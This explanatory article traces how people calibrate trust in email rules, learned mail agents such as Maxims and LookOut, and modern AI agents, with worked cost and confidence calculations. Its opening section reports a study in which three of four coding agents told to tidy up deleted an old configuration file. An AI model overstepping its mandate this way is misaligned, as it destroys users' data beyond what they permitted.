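# How users calibrate trust in learned filters and AI agents that act for them

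## What it means to trust software that acts for you

People let software sort their mail, file their documents, book their meetings and send messages in their name. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in such software matches its reliability. The idea comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who had to decide when to leave a machine in control. Researchers in human-computer interaction later applied it to email filters, office assistants and AI agents. An agent is software that takes actions for a user, such as deleting or sending a message, rather than only giving advice.

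An airline emails a passenger to say that it has moved their flight by a day and needs a reply. The airline sends its weekly promotions from the same address, and three kinds of software might delete the email before the passenger reads it.

A rule-based filter acts on explicit conditions that a person can read. If the owner once wrote a rule to delete mail from the sender's address, the filter deletes the flight notice. A learned filter derives its behaviour from examples or from the user's corrections. If the owner has marked thirty of the airline's promotions as junk, the filter has probably learned to associate the address, the layout and some of the vocabulary with junk. Whether it treats the flight notice as junk depends on how it weighs those features against a word like "rebooking". A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions and carries them out through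 software tools, such as a mail program's commands for moving and deleting messages. If the owner asks it to tidy the inbox, the result depends on which messages the model treats as important and what it takes "tidy" to permit.

That last question also causes trouble outside email. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that write and run code, points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer from context what it may do. In the paper's opening example, four agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old configuration file, which the paper counts as overstepping.

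### Trust, reliance and calibration

Studies of AI agents still take their basic vocabulary from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on psychology, sociology and research on organisations. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or another human being) will help to achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which covers what the person lets the system do and how much of its work the person checks.

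Lee and See borrowed the link between trust and reliance from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of setting up the system also affect whether people rely on it. The owner of the airline message may trust a filter but never switch on automatic deletion because the settings menu is tedious, or may distrust an agent but let it run because four thousand unread messages are waiting.

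Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and it tends to lead to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them, and it leads people to leave useful systems idle. The review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See therefore advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

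A person can also trust a whole system or only one of its functions. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and the experiments they reviewed suggest that people are capable of it. Operators who saw one automatic controller fail did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) likewise set their trust in current AI agents task by task. For mail, the functions can be roughly ranked by delegation level, meaning how much the system may do unasked: suggest, label, move, delete or send.

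### What studies measure

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers use substitutes. Four of them recur in work on filters and agents.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire rating | Agreement with statements such as "the filter sorts my mail correctly" | One score may cover many different actions |
| Stated willingness | Whether a person would use the system, or would let it do a given task | The person risks nothing by answering |
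| Delegation level | The most that the person lets the system do unasked | Workload, convenience, default settings |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong or dangerous proposed actions that the person stops when asked to approve them | Fatigue, habit, time pressure |

There is reasonable evidence that questionnaires measure trust itself. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, describes how McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item trust scale on contemporary AI applications and developed a three-item version. Ratings on both scales changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But a high score is desirable only if the system deserves that trust, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

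To measure a catch rate, researchers must know in advance which actions are wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant faced 18 actions by an AI assistant. The task required 11 of them, and the other 7 overreached. Participants either decided whether to allow each action or wrote rules to handle them. The study needed the legitimate actions because, without them, a participant who denied everything would appear to supervise perfectly.

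None of these measures can show calibration on its own, because calibration also depends on how reliable the system actually is. Without that information, researchers are limited in what they can conclude from public accounts of agent use. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and drew no conclusions about calibration because a post does not reveal how well the agent had performed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had correct answers to compare with. It asked participants whether they trusted a result and counted their trust as calibrated when they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

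This score is sensible, but if a system is right nine times in ten, a participant who trusts everything scores 90 per cent without telling good results from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, raise a related objection to studies that only count how often people agree with AI advice. In their review of 22 experiments, they treat reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

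The measures also conflict, often for ordinary reasons. *Awareness, Training and Trust in Interaction with Adaptive Spam Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2009) compared trust ratings with delegation levels among 43 people at work. Those who let a filter delete mail did not report reliably higher trust than those who only let it label mail. Only four participants allowed deletion, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The interviews suggest a cause. People who received mail from new clients could not risk losing a message, a concern that has little to do with their opinion of the filter.

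People can also rely on a system they don't fully trust because it is available. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the accuracy of AI but used it heavily, in part because they could reach it at two in the morning. They consulted human experts less, even though they trusted them more. Approvals are also an unreliable sign of trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when time was short. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or habit, and a designer who interprets it as growing trust would widen the agent's permissions at the wrong time.

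### When a system should ask first

How much trust an action deserves depends on how often the system is right and how bad a mistake would be. The calculation below illustrates this with invented costs and loosely follows the expected-cost reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999).

Suppose that a system is about to take an action and has probability p of being right. It can show an approval prompt, which is a request that the user allow or refuse the action. The prompt costs the user an amount a, whether or not the action is right. A wrong action costs c. Assume for now that the user always catches an error when the prompt appears. Asking then costs a every time, and acting unasked costs (1 − p)c on average. Acting unasked is cheaper when

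(1 − p)c < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a/c.

Let a be 5 seconds. If a wrong label wastes 10 seconds of the user's time, the threshold is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. If a wrong deletion leads to 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) of searching and telephoning, the threshold is 1 − 5/1,800, or about 0.997, which allows no more than one error in 360. A filter that is right 95 per cent of the time is well above the threshold for labelling but well below the one for deleting, although it makes the same judgement about the same message in both cases. Users cannot express this difference in a single answer to the question "do you trust your spam filter?"

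Designers can move the threshold by changing c. If deleted mail stays in a trash folder and the user can retrieve it within a minute, the threshold drops to about 0.92, provided the user notices the loss before the folder empties. For a similar reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action.

Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, used a more general form of the argument. His test system, LookOut, examined each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier whose training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option two utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is),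 one for the case where the user wanted the service and one for the case where the user did not. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same shape. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the best choice at any point is the highest line. In the typical case two crossings matter. Below the lower one the system should do nothing, between the two it should ask, and above the upper one it should act. The expression 1 − a/c is the upper crossing in the special case where a correct unasked action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c and a question always costs a.

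The lower crossing depends on how much time the user loses when the filter does nothing. Suppose a junk message left in the inbox wastes 10 seconds. A 5-second question is then worth asking only if 10p is greater than 5, which means the message is more likely than not to be junk. The filter should therefore leave a message alone when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.997, and delete without asking only when p is above 0.997.

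LookOut's users could set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds. This let them choose explicitly how much to delegate, though Horvitz reported no test of whether they chose well. He also observed that the right thresholds change with circumstances, because an unwanted interruption does more harm to someone absorbed in another task.

The simple version's weakest assumption is that a prompt always exposes an error. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recognised hidden defects in an agent's work in only 30 of 71 cases. If the user catches a share k of errors, the expected loss from asking is a + (1 − k)(1 − p)c, and the threshold for acting unasked becomes 1 − a/(kc). For deletion, the threshold falls from 0.997 to 0.994 when k is one half. The expected loss shows the effect more clearly. When p is 0.99, the user loses an average of 18 seconds per message if the filter never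 asks. Asking reduces the loss to 5 seconds if the user catches every error, but only to 14 seconds if the user catches half.

### Inspecting a rule and judging a record

A threshold is of little use to someone who cannot estimate p, and the evidence available for estimating it differs between rules and learned systems. Lee and See distinguish evidence about performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

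A readable rule gives the user nearly complete evidence about process. The owner of the airline rule can see that it will delete every message from that address, including a flight notice the airline hasn't sent yet. Deleting that notice is a mistake, but a predictable one, and people seem to tolerate predictable errors more easily. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant fault, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. An owner who notices the problem with the airline rule can add an exception for booking changes and keep using it.

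A learned filter may have no such sentence to read, so the user has to judge it by its record, an explanation or its reputation. Five correct labels in a row are enough to reject, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the possibility that the filter is right no more than half the time. But to reject an error rate of one in 360, the user would need to see about 1,080 correct deletions in a row, which hardly anyone will check, and to assume that next month's mail resembles last month's. Wrong deletions are also hard to notice, because the missing flight notice leaves no gap in the inbox. Lee and See describe the same difficulty in industrial plants. Operators could watch automation that supplied information without relying on it, but they could watch automation that carried out actions only by putting it in charge.

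With a filter, the user can partly get around this by letting it label messages for some months, checking the labels, and allowing deletion later, since the underlying judgement (junk or not) stays the same. This method works poorly for a language-model agent, because a month of accurate labels is weak evidence of what the agent will do when someone asks it to tidy up.

Explanations are meant to supply the missing evidence about process, for instance by listing the words that counted towards "junk". Lee and See recommended that designers show intermediate results in a form people can follow, and simplify the algorithm where possible. A complex algorithm may perform better but be much harder to understand, so they suggested that in some settings a simpler, less capable system might be the better choice because its users know when to rely on it. They left the size of that trade-off as an open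 research question. Explanations can also persuade users without informing them. In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, explanations gave users an illusion that the system was competent.

Reputation is the easiest evidence to get and the least closely related to the user's own mail. Lee and See describe an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. Someone installing a new agent often has little to go on except its reputation and the vendor's description of its purpose. First impressions formed this way can last, because people who distrust a system tend not to use it and so see little of the performance that might have changed their minds.

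## Mail rules that users wrote themselves: the Information Lens

People should find mail rules they wrote themselves easy to judge, because they don't need an explanation of what a rule does or a long record of its performance. Much of the early evidence on how these people behave comes from the Information Lens, an experimental email add-on that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed in 1985 and 1986. It let users write rules to sort, mark or delete messages, and staff at a corporate research laboratory tried it on their daily mail.

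### How a rule worked

Malone, Grant and Turbak (1986) wanted to filter messages without software that understood ordinary language. In *The information lens*, they proposed message templates with labelled fields, such as the date or place of a meeting, that a rule could check. The third version of Lens, which was the most popular, dropped the templates, and people managed with the fields that every email has.

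To write a rule, the user filled in a form that looked much like a blank email. The upper part held the conditions, with boxes for the sender, recipient, subject and text. The lower part held the action, such as moving the message to a folder, deleting it, printing it or marking it urgent. One sample rule moved any message with "Want-Ads", the name of a mailing list, in the recipient box and "Car" in the subject box to a folder named Car.

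Users also decided when their rules ran, by grouping them into rulesets. A "new mail" ruleset ran automatically when messages reached the user's computer, before the user saw them. An on-demand ruleset ran only when the user started it, on whatever folder the user chose.

The designers had planned only for rules that ran automatically. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Users and Customizable Software*, Mackay (1990) traces on-demand rules to a user who found that a debugging command would run his rules on mail he had already read. He rewrote the rules to file messages and ran them whenever his inbox needed clearing. Several colleagues who had refused to try Lens joined the study when they heard about this, and the third version, released in January 1988, supported both kinds of ruleset.

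### Who wrote rules and who did not

About 60 people worked at the laboratory, which belonged to a large American company. They had relied on email for more than fifteen years and received an average of 30 to 35 messages a day, many from mailing lists. Before installing Lens, Mackay interviewed 23 of them about how they handled mail and what rules they would like, and published the results in *Diversity in the Use of Electronic Mail* (1988). Eighteen of the 23 later tried Lens. She interviewed users again every one to three months, while the software saved a copy of their rules about once a week.

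The main analysis in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?* (Mackay, Malone and colleagues, 1989) covers 13 people who had used the third version for at least three months, including four programmers, a secretary and six scientists with no formal training in computing. Together they had 190 rules, about 15 each, ranging from 2 to 35 per person. All 13 wrote their own rules and none mentioned any difficulty. That is encouraging, but they were volunteers who had stayed with the system, and Mackay had helped participants in the previous phase write their first rule. In an earlier working paper with the same title, which counts 180 rules, Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1988) acknowledged that the laboratory's staff were probably better educated and more used to advanced computers than most office workers.

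The number of rules was a poor guide to how much people valued them. One user said that two rules had changed his life, while another wrote 98 and called them only somewhat effective.

Some people wrote no rules, often for reasons that had little to do with distrust. One couldn't think of a useful rule. Two administrators turned Lens down. The first received 50 to 100 messages a day but usually went home with fewer than ten in the inbox, and saw no need for help. The second had more than a thousand messages waiting, felt too overwhelmed to learn a new tool, and did not want to risk using a prototype. Mackay thought the people most likely to experiment were those close to their limit but still coping.

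Distrust kept some people from using Lens, although it is unclear how many. Five of the 23 people in the first interviews declined to use it. In her 1988 article, Mackay lists their reasons as reluctance to try a prototype, satisfaction with their existing habits, and an incompatible computer. In her thesis, she lists reluctance to try a prototype and a lack of trust in Lens to handle mail they had not seen.

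### Reading first, then running the rules

Mackay and colleagues observed that most users skimmed the messages in their inboxes before they ran an on-demand ruleset. Users could not do this with new-mail rules, which ran before anyone could see the messages. Of the 13 users, five had only new-mail rulesets, three had only on-demand ones, and five had both. Ten users therefore let at least some rules act on mail they had not seen, and slightly more than half of all the rules ran this way.

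The order of events also suggests that users were not skimming to check their rules. Reading the inbox before running a ruleset doesn't show a person what the rules will do with the messages. To check that, the person would have to look in the folders afterwards, and few people seem to have done so. When Mackay asked in follow-up interviews whether the rules had moved messages correctly, several users were surprised, because it had not occurred to them that a rule might fail. Only three people mentioned using the system's own records to evaluate their rules.

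The data better fit a simpler explanation, that people who skimmed first mostly used rules to file mail after reading it and did not want the software to decide what they should read. The user who discovered the debugging command wanted to file mail this way. Running rules on demand also let people choose when to apply them. A user back from a trip could run a strict set of rules that would have been wrong on an ordinary day. Mackay points out that people easily recognise situations such as "I'm busy", which software has trouble detecting.

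Distrust still influenced some of these choices. "I don't trust a formula for sorting mail before I see it," one person told Mackay, adding that they might never look at the sorted messages again. Reading first protected such users from the most serious kind of error, which was missing a message entirely. A bad rule could still misfile a message, but only after they had seen it. They didn't need to trust the rule very much, so they had little reason to examine it.

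One of these cautious users later changed his mind. He had written seven rules for sorting mail he had already looked at, but refused to let anything happen automatically, and his inbox once held over 1,100 messages. He was about to leave on a long trip when the third version of Lens required everyone to write their rules again. Short of time, he wrote one new-mail rule that moved messages addressed to him personally into a priority folder, and soon added another that forwarded mail about a conference he was organising to an assistant. When he returned, most of the important messages had been separated from the rest. He kept the arrangement, and said these two rules had changed his life.

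Like the plant operators in Lee and See's review, he could see how automatic rules performed only by letting them run. He was in a hurry, so he did this before he had any evidence that they would work. The risk was moderate because neither rule deleted anything and the remaining mail stayed in his inbox.

In the 1988 interviews, Mackay divided people into seven "prioritizers", who wanted help before reading their mail, and 13 "archivers", who wanted help storing it afterwards. The prioritizers had smaller inboxes, averaging 62 messages against the archivers' 502, and were more likely to feel in control. The comparison cannot show that prioritising helped, because the groups were small and Mackay warns that most of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

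The division also weakened when the software changed. Mackay followed ten people from the second version of Lens, which allowed only one ruleset, to the next, which allowed several. With one ruleset, five sorted their mail before reading it and five sorted it after. Once they could have several, seven of the ten did both. This suggests that the same person will trust rules to handle some messages unseen but insist on reading others first. Mackay's two types nevertheless became well known, and Bellotti et al. (2005) later criticised the best-known field studies of email for sorting people's practices along a few seemingly separate dimensions.

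### How people wrote rules that deleted mail

Twenty-one per cent of the rules deleted messages. About half of these rules, 20 in all, targeted unimportant mailing lists, the most common target. Mackay and colleagues give the share as 74 per cent, but they count only the 27 delete rules that tested the recipient field.

Users wrote delete rules with more care than others. Sixty per cent of delete rules tested more than one field, compared with 32 per cent of the rules that moved messages. The researchers suggest that users added conditions because a wrong deletion does more damage than a wrong move. If so, users were informally making the threshold calculation described in the previous section.

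Users were especially careful when deleting mail by a person's name. Only five delete rules referred to a person, and all five contained further conditions. Two of the unwanted senders were an outsider who advertised new-age seminars and a part-time employee who announced aerobics classes to the entire laboratory. The rules would have let through a personal message from either sender, though nobody expected one. In another article from the same research, *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay reports that most people were uncomfortable deleting everything from one sender, even one who had never written anything of interest.

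How much an error mattered also depended on the user's job. Mackay found that managers could use strict delete rules because anyone who got no answer would write again, telephone or stop by. Secretaries and people who maintained software received much of their work by email and could not refuse it, so they had to accept more unwanted messages to avoid losing a request. So two people could be equally confident in the same rule and still be right to use it differently.

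When a rule deleted a message, Lens kept it on the screen for a while with a line through it, so the user could still notice and open it. One user stayed on mailing lists he didn't want and let a rule delete their messages. Now and then he looked at one that had caught his eye, and he was almost always disappointed and agreed with the deletion. This gave him a small, regular sample of the rule's decisions with almost no effort. He also switched the rule between deleting and moving messages, depending on how busy he was and whether the topic was currently relevant.

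### When a readable rule was wrong

Mackay and her colleagues published no error rate for the rules, but they described one rule that misfired. It looked for the letters "AI" in the recipient field and was meant to collect messages from several mailing lists on artificial intelligence, but it also collected messages from a list called Sailing. The mistake was predictable from how the rule matched letters, and a user who noticed it could have fixed the rule in a minute.

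Users rarely checked their rules. When the third version of Lens forced them to start again, most of the ten users Mackay followed began with fewer rules than before, and one dropped from 98 to 23. She suggests that they had kept ineffective rules because they never checked them, and reconsidered them only when they had to rewrite them. The drop may also have had other causes, since some users were short of time and a new box covering both the "To" and "cc" fields let one rule replace two. But her interviews fit her explanation, as six people changed their rules shortly after she visited and asked about them. Her questions probably made this group more attentive to their rules than users whom no researcher visited.

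A rule could also do what its author intended and still cause trouble. One user wrote a rule that moved project messages to a separate folder, but then he didn't open the folder. He went back to leaving important mail in his inbox, which he looked at every day. Inspecting the rule would not have revealed the problem, because his mistake was assuming that he would check the folder.

Users found borrowed rules harder to judge than rules they wrote themselves. A skilled programmer at the laboratory wrote almost 100 rules, and a colleague copied the entire set. According to Mackay, the colleague soon found them unsuitable and stopped using Lens for many months. He could read all the rules, but they were written for someone else's mail. People who borrowed only one or two rules at a time seem to have done better. One such pair of rules kept a popular author's jokes and deleted everyone else's.

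Nobody at the laboratory had a learned filter to compare with these rules, so the study doesn't show whether people would have checked a learned filter more closely. Pazzani later asked people to rate mail rules that a machine had learned. Lens had one feature that wrote a rule's condition from an example the user chose. When a dull discussion began on a mailing list, the user could press a button, and Lens would delete all later replies with the same subject line. Four of the 13 experienced users adopted this "boring" rule and were very happy with it. They didn't have to fill in the form, and they could still read the condition because it was just a subject line.

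## An email agent that earns permission by learning: Maxims

The "boring" button in the Information Lens turned one example the user chose into a rule. In 1993 Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Laboratory proposed an email agent that would gather its own examples by watching the user handle mail. The agent would do nothing at first, then suggest actions after collecting some examples, and later carry out some of them unasked. Maes expected users' trust to grow with the agent's competence because they would have watched it learn. Her group's email agent, Maxims, worked with Eudora, a commercial mail program.

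### Why the agent started with almost no knowledge

Maes and Kozierok (1993) argued in *Learning Interface Agents* that user-written rules demand too much of people, who have to notice that a rule would help, take the trouble to create it, express it in an abstract language and update it when their habits change. The Information Lens study supports part of this. Its experienced users reported no difficulty writing rules, but they rarely checked the ones they had.

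Experts could instead supply an agent with knowledge about mail and offices. Maes and Kozierok objected that this takes a huge amount of work and produces an agent that cannot adapt to one person's habits. Maes added in *Intelligent Software* (Scientific American, 1995) that people may find it hard to trust an agent that someone else has instructed.

A learning agent avoids both problems if its user's behaviour is repetitive and differs from other people's. It starts out incompetent, which Maes and Kozierok considered an advantage. Ben Shneiderman, who later debated Maes, had argued that a sophisticated and autonomous agent would leave a new user feeling out of control, and they agreed. An agent that improves slowly gives the user time to work out how it makes decisions.

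Maes returned to the problem in a 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. According to *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, she asked how an agent acquires competence and how designers can guarantee that users feel comfortable delegating to it. Comfort is a weaker goal than calibration, since people can feel comfortable with an agent that makes serious mistakes. Whether the design also produced calibrated trust depends on how the agent measured its confidence.

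### How the agent calculated its confidence

Each time the user dealt with a message, the agent stored a description of it and the action the user took. The description covered features the programmers had chosen, such as the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line and whether the user had replied. Maes and Kozierok called the method memory-based learning because the agent kept the individual cases instead of condensing them into rules.

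When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every stored message:

distance = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × distance between the two values).

Two values were close if the user had usually responded to them with the same action. A feature had a large weight if its value in the new message had predicted the user's action well in the past. If the user nearly always filed one colleague's messages in the same folder, the sender counted heavily whenever that colleague wrote.

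The agent then took the closest N stored messages, for example five, and gave each action found among them a score. The score was the sum of 1/distance over the messages that the user had treated in that way, so nearer messages counted for more. The agent predicted the action with the highest score and calculated its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × n/N.

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest message with the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest message with any other action. Among neighbours within a fixed maximum distance, n₁ is the number with the predicted action, n₂ is the number with other actions, and n is the total. The formula works only if n₂ is set to 1 when none of these neighbours had another action. The agent replaced negative results with zero.

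Confidence is therefore high when the predicted action has more precedents, and closer ones, than the competing actions. The factor n/N lowers confidence when the agent has seen few similar messages.

Two thresholds determined how the agent used this number. Below the "tell-me" threshold, the agent stayed silent unless the user asked for its guess. Between the tell-me and "do-it" thresholds it made a suggestion, and above the do-it threshold it acted without asking. It kept a record of its automatic actions for the user to inspect. According to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995), Maxims showed its suggestions in an extra column beside the messages.

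Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action. Maes and Kozierok suggested a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. The same reasoning applies to the threshold for showing an approval prompt. Schiaffino (2006) described the two-threshold scheme as the most common approach in agents of this type.

### One message under two settings

Take the airline's notice that it has moved a passenger's flight. Suppose that the agent uses only two features, the sender with a weight of 0.6 and the subject line with a weight of 0.4. These weights and the distances below are invented. The five nearest stored messages are:

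| Stored message | What the user did | Distance from the flight notice |
|---|---|---|
| Airline promotion, March | Deleted it | 0.4 |
| Airline promotion, April | Deleted it | 0.4 |
| Airline promotion, May | Deleted it | 0.4 |
| Hotel's change to a booking | Filed it under Travel | 0.8 |
| Train tickets | Filed them under Travel | 1.0 |

The promotions have the same sender as the notice but very different subjects, so each distance is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. The hotel's message has a different sender but a partly similar subject, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The train tickets differ in both sender and subject.

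Deleting scores 3 × 1/0.4, or 7.5. Filing under Travel scores 1/0.8 + 1/1.0, or 2.25. The agent predicts that the user will delete the notice. If all five messages are within the maximum distance, its confidence is

(1 − (0.4/3) / (0.8/2)) × 5/5 = 0.67.

A cautious user sets the tell-me threshold at 0.3 and the do-it threshold for deletion at 0.95. The agent suggests deleting the notice, and the user sees it and files it under Travel instead. A bold user sets the thresholds at 0.1 and 0.6. The agent deletes the notice, and the user finds out only by reading the record of automatic actions or turning up for the wrong flight.

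The agent's later behaviour also differs between the two users. For the cautious user, it stores the notice as a new example. If the airline then sends a similarly worded notice at a distance of 0.1 from the first, and the other distances stay the same, filing under Travel scores 11.25 and deletion scores 7.5, so the agent suggests the right folder with a confidence of 0.63. For the bold user, the agent receives no correction unless the user finds the mistake.

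The user could teach the agent in other ways, such as making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into a folder. The agent stored this message as an example whose blank fields matched anything, although creating it resembles writing a rule. Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much weight to give such examples relative to real ones, so a user who wanted a firm rule could not be sure of getting one.

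### What the researchers tested

In 1993 Maes and Kozierok had results only from simulated users. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of invitations and scheduling problems, and all seven eventually made mostly correct predictions. They gave high confidence to most of the correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok had started to test a calendar agent on people in their own office and planned to do the same with the email agent.

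This is the most direct evidence that the confidence score was informative. But the paper gives no error rates, and it plots the results of only one agent, which the researchers considered representative. Simulated users are also easier to learn from than real ones. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real people to slow the agents down, though they believed the method could handle them.

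*Collaborative Interface Agents* (Lashkari, Metral and Maes, 1994) used real mail, about 100 messages over three days from each of two graduate students in the research group. The paper calls them Calvin and Hobbes. Hobbes's agent was experienced, while Calvin's began with an empty memory. With the tell-me threshold at 0.1 for every action, Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples, little more than a day's mail, before it could make suggestions consistently.

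Calvin's agent made several mistakes at the start and several more towards the end, when a new pattern appeared in his behaviour. Lashkari and colleagues did not count the mistakes. They treated rising confidence as improving performance, so their results cannot show whether a more confident agent was right more often.

Their main interest was a shortcut in which Calvin's agent could ask Hobbes's agent what it would do, then compare the answers with Calvin's actions to learn how far to trust them. With this help, it made confident and accurate predictions as soon as Calvin switched it on. Both students filed messages from a music mailing list for later reading, but Hobbes deleted personal mail after reading it, while Calvin filed it. If Calvin's agent had followed Hobbes's example with personal mail, it would have deleted messages Calvin wanted to keep.

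The shortcut also weakens the original argument about trust, which was that users would come to understand the agent while it was still learning. If the agent's confidence is high on the first day, users have to decide how much to delegate before they have seen it handle any of their mail, much like the programmer's colleague who copied almost 100 Lens rules.

Lashkari and colleagues reported that several people were using the agent on their own mail, but the paper's results do not cover what these people delegated, which thresholds they chose or whether their trust grew. Maes wrote in 1995 that experiments with agents had been limited and only hinted at what might be possible. This gap was common. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, a book chapter on agent design, observed that researchers had done relatively little work on how people might experience agents.

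### Shneiderman's objection

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing, see the result at once and can reverse it. He and Maes debated agents at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

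He argued that people who can predict what a system will do feel in control of it, and that people who feel in control are willing to take responsibility for the results. In a written statement for the second debate, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he doubted that software could work out users' intentions as easily as its promoters believed. He also warned that users who are unsure what an automatic system will do in an emergency tend to switch it off, even when it could help.

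The email agent was hard to predict in this way because it recalculated its feature weights at intervals, perhaps overnight, and discarded its oldest examples when its memory filled up. It could therefore treat the same message differently in June and July even if the user hadn't changed any settings, whereas a Lens rule stayed the same until someone edited it.

Maes and Kozierok addressed this problem by having the agent show the similar cases behind a decision. In the airline example, the cautious user would see three deleted promotions beside the flight notice and immediately recognise the mistake. The explanation is easy to understand, but the user sees it only when the agent makes its decision. To predict that decision before the notice came, the user would have had to know how heavily the agent weighted the airline's address.

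Maes agreed in the debate that users must understand an agent and be able to take back control. She presented agents as an addition to well-designed interfaces, for work that people would rather not do. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would leave the job to a mechanic. She didn't mind giving up control over the details if the result was satisfactory.

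That reply is convincing for tasks where the customer can judge the result. A driver finds out fairly soon whether the engine runs, but a passenger can't judge the deletion of a notice they never saw. Maes also said she had concentrated on applications where errors, such as recommending the wrong web page, do little harm. This is a reasonable defence of an agent that recommends pages, but it fits Maxims less well because Maxims could also handle forwarding and deletion.

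Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He did not object to adaptation below the surface, such as a computer rearranging files on a disk or an engine adjusting its fuel mixture, as long as the user could still predict what would happen at the surface. This concession does not cover a mail agent that moves and deletes messages, because those actions change what the user sees.

Maes and Shneiderman came closer to agreeing about responsibility. Maes's 1995 article had left open whether users should answer for what their agents do, but by 1997 she thought they should, as with other software. In the second debate, Shneiderman described how a colleague had taken pictures with his autofocus camera, almost all of them unusable because the camera had focused on the background. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the photographer for pressing the button and perhaps the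 manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. Responsibility could be divided in a similar way if Maxims deleted a flight notice, since the user would have chosen the threshold but not the formula.

Finally, he asked for studies of real users doing real tasks. Maes mentioned a test with 200 people, in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods on a marketplace called Kasbah. The agents negotiated within limits their owners had set. For example, a seller might tell the agent to ask $12 for a CD and accept no less than $9. The test therefore could not show whether people trust limits that an agent has learned. Horvitz later tried to combine the two approaches in LookOut.

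### What delegating costs the user

In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Milewski and Lewis discussed the drawbacks of handing work to software. The agent that Maes and Kozierok described required the user to choose thresholds, consider suggestions, read the record of automatic actions and correct mistakes. When the calendar agent was wrong, it also prompted the user to say whether its ratings of people and topics had caused the mistake.

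Checking suggestions can use up most of the time they save. Suppose that filing a message by hand takes three seconds and checking a suggested folder takes two. An agent that only makes suggestions then saves one second per message, or half a minute a day for someone who receives 30 messages. Users save much more time if they let the agent act alone, so they have a reason to lower the do-it threshold before they have much evidence that doing so is safe.

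### Whether the confidence score deserves trust

The thresholds protect the user only if the agent is right more often when it is more confident. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it measures how well the nearest examples agree, not how likely the agent is to be right.

The flight notice shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the user has never filed any travel mail, so that all five neighbours are deleted promotions at a distance of 0.4 and the nearest message with a different action is still 0.8 away. Confidence in deletion becomes

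(1 − (0.4/5) / (0.8/1)) × 5/5 = 0.9.

The agent was 67 per cent confident in the wrong action with two relevant examples of travel mail in its memory, and 90 per cent confident without them. The factor n/N is supposed to restrain an inexperienced agent, but it doesn't help here because the agent has seen plenty of similar messages, though none that were relevant. Discarding old examples could cause the same problem for a user who travels once a year.

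A user could still interpret the score by checking how often the agent had been right at each level of confidence. For this purpose, Maes and Kozierok proposed showing users a graph of correct and incorrect predictions so they could choose reasonable thresholds. A few weeks of such data might be enough for filing, but deletion would again require a longer record than most people would check.

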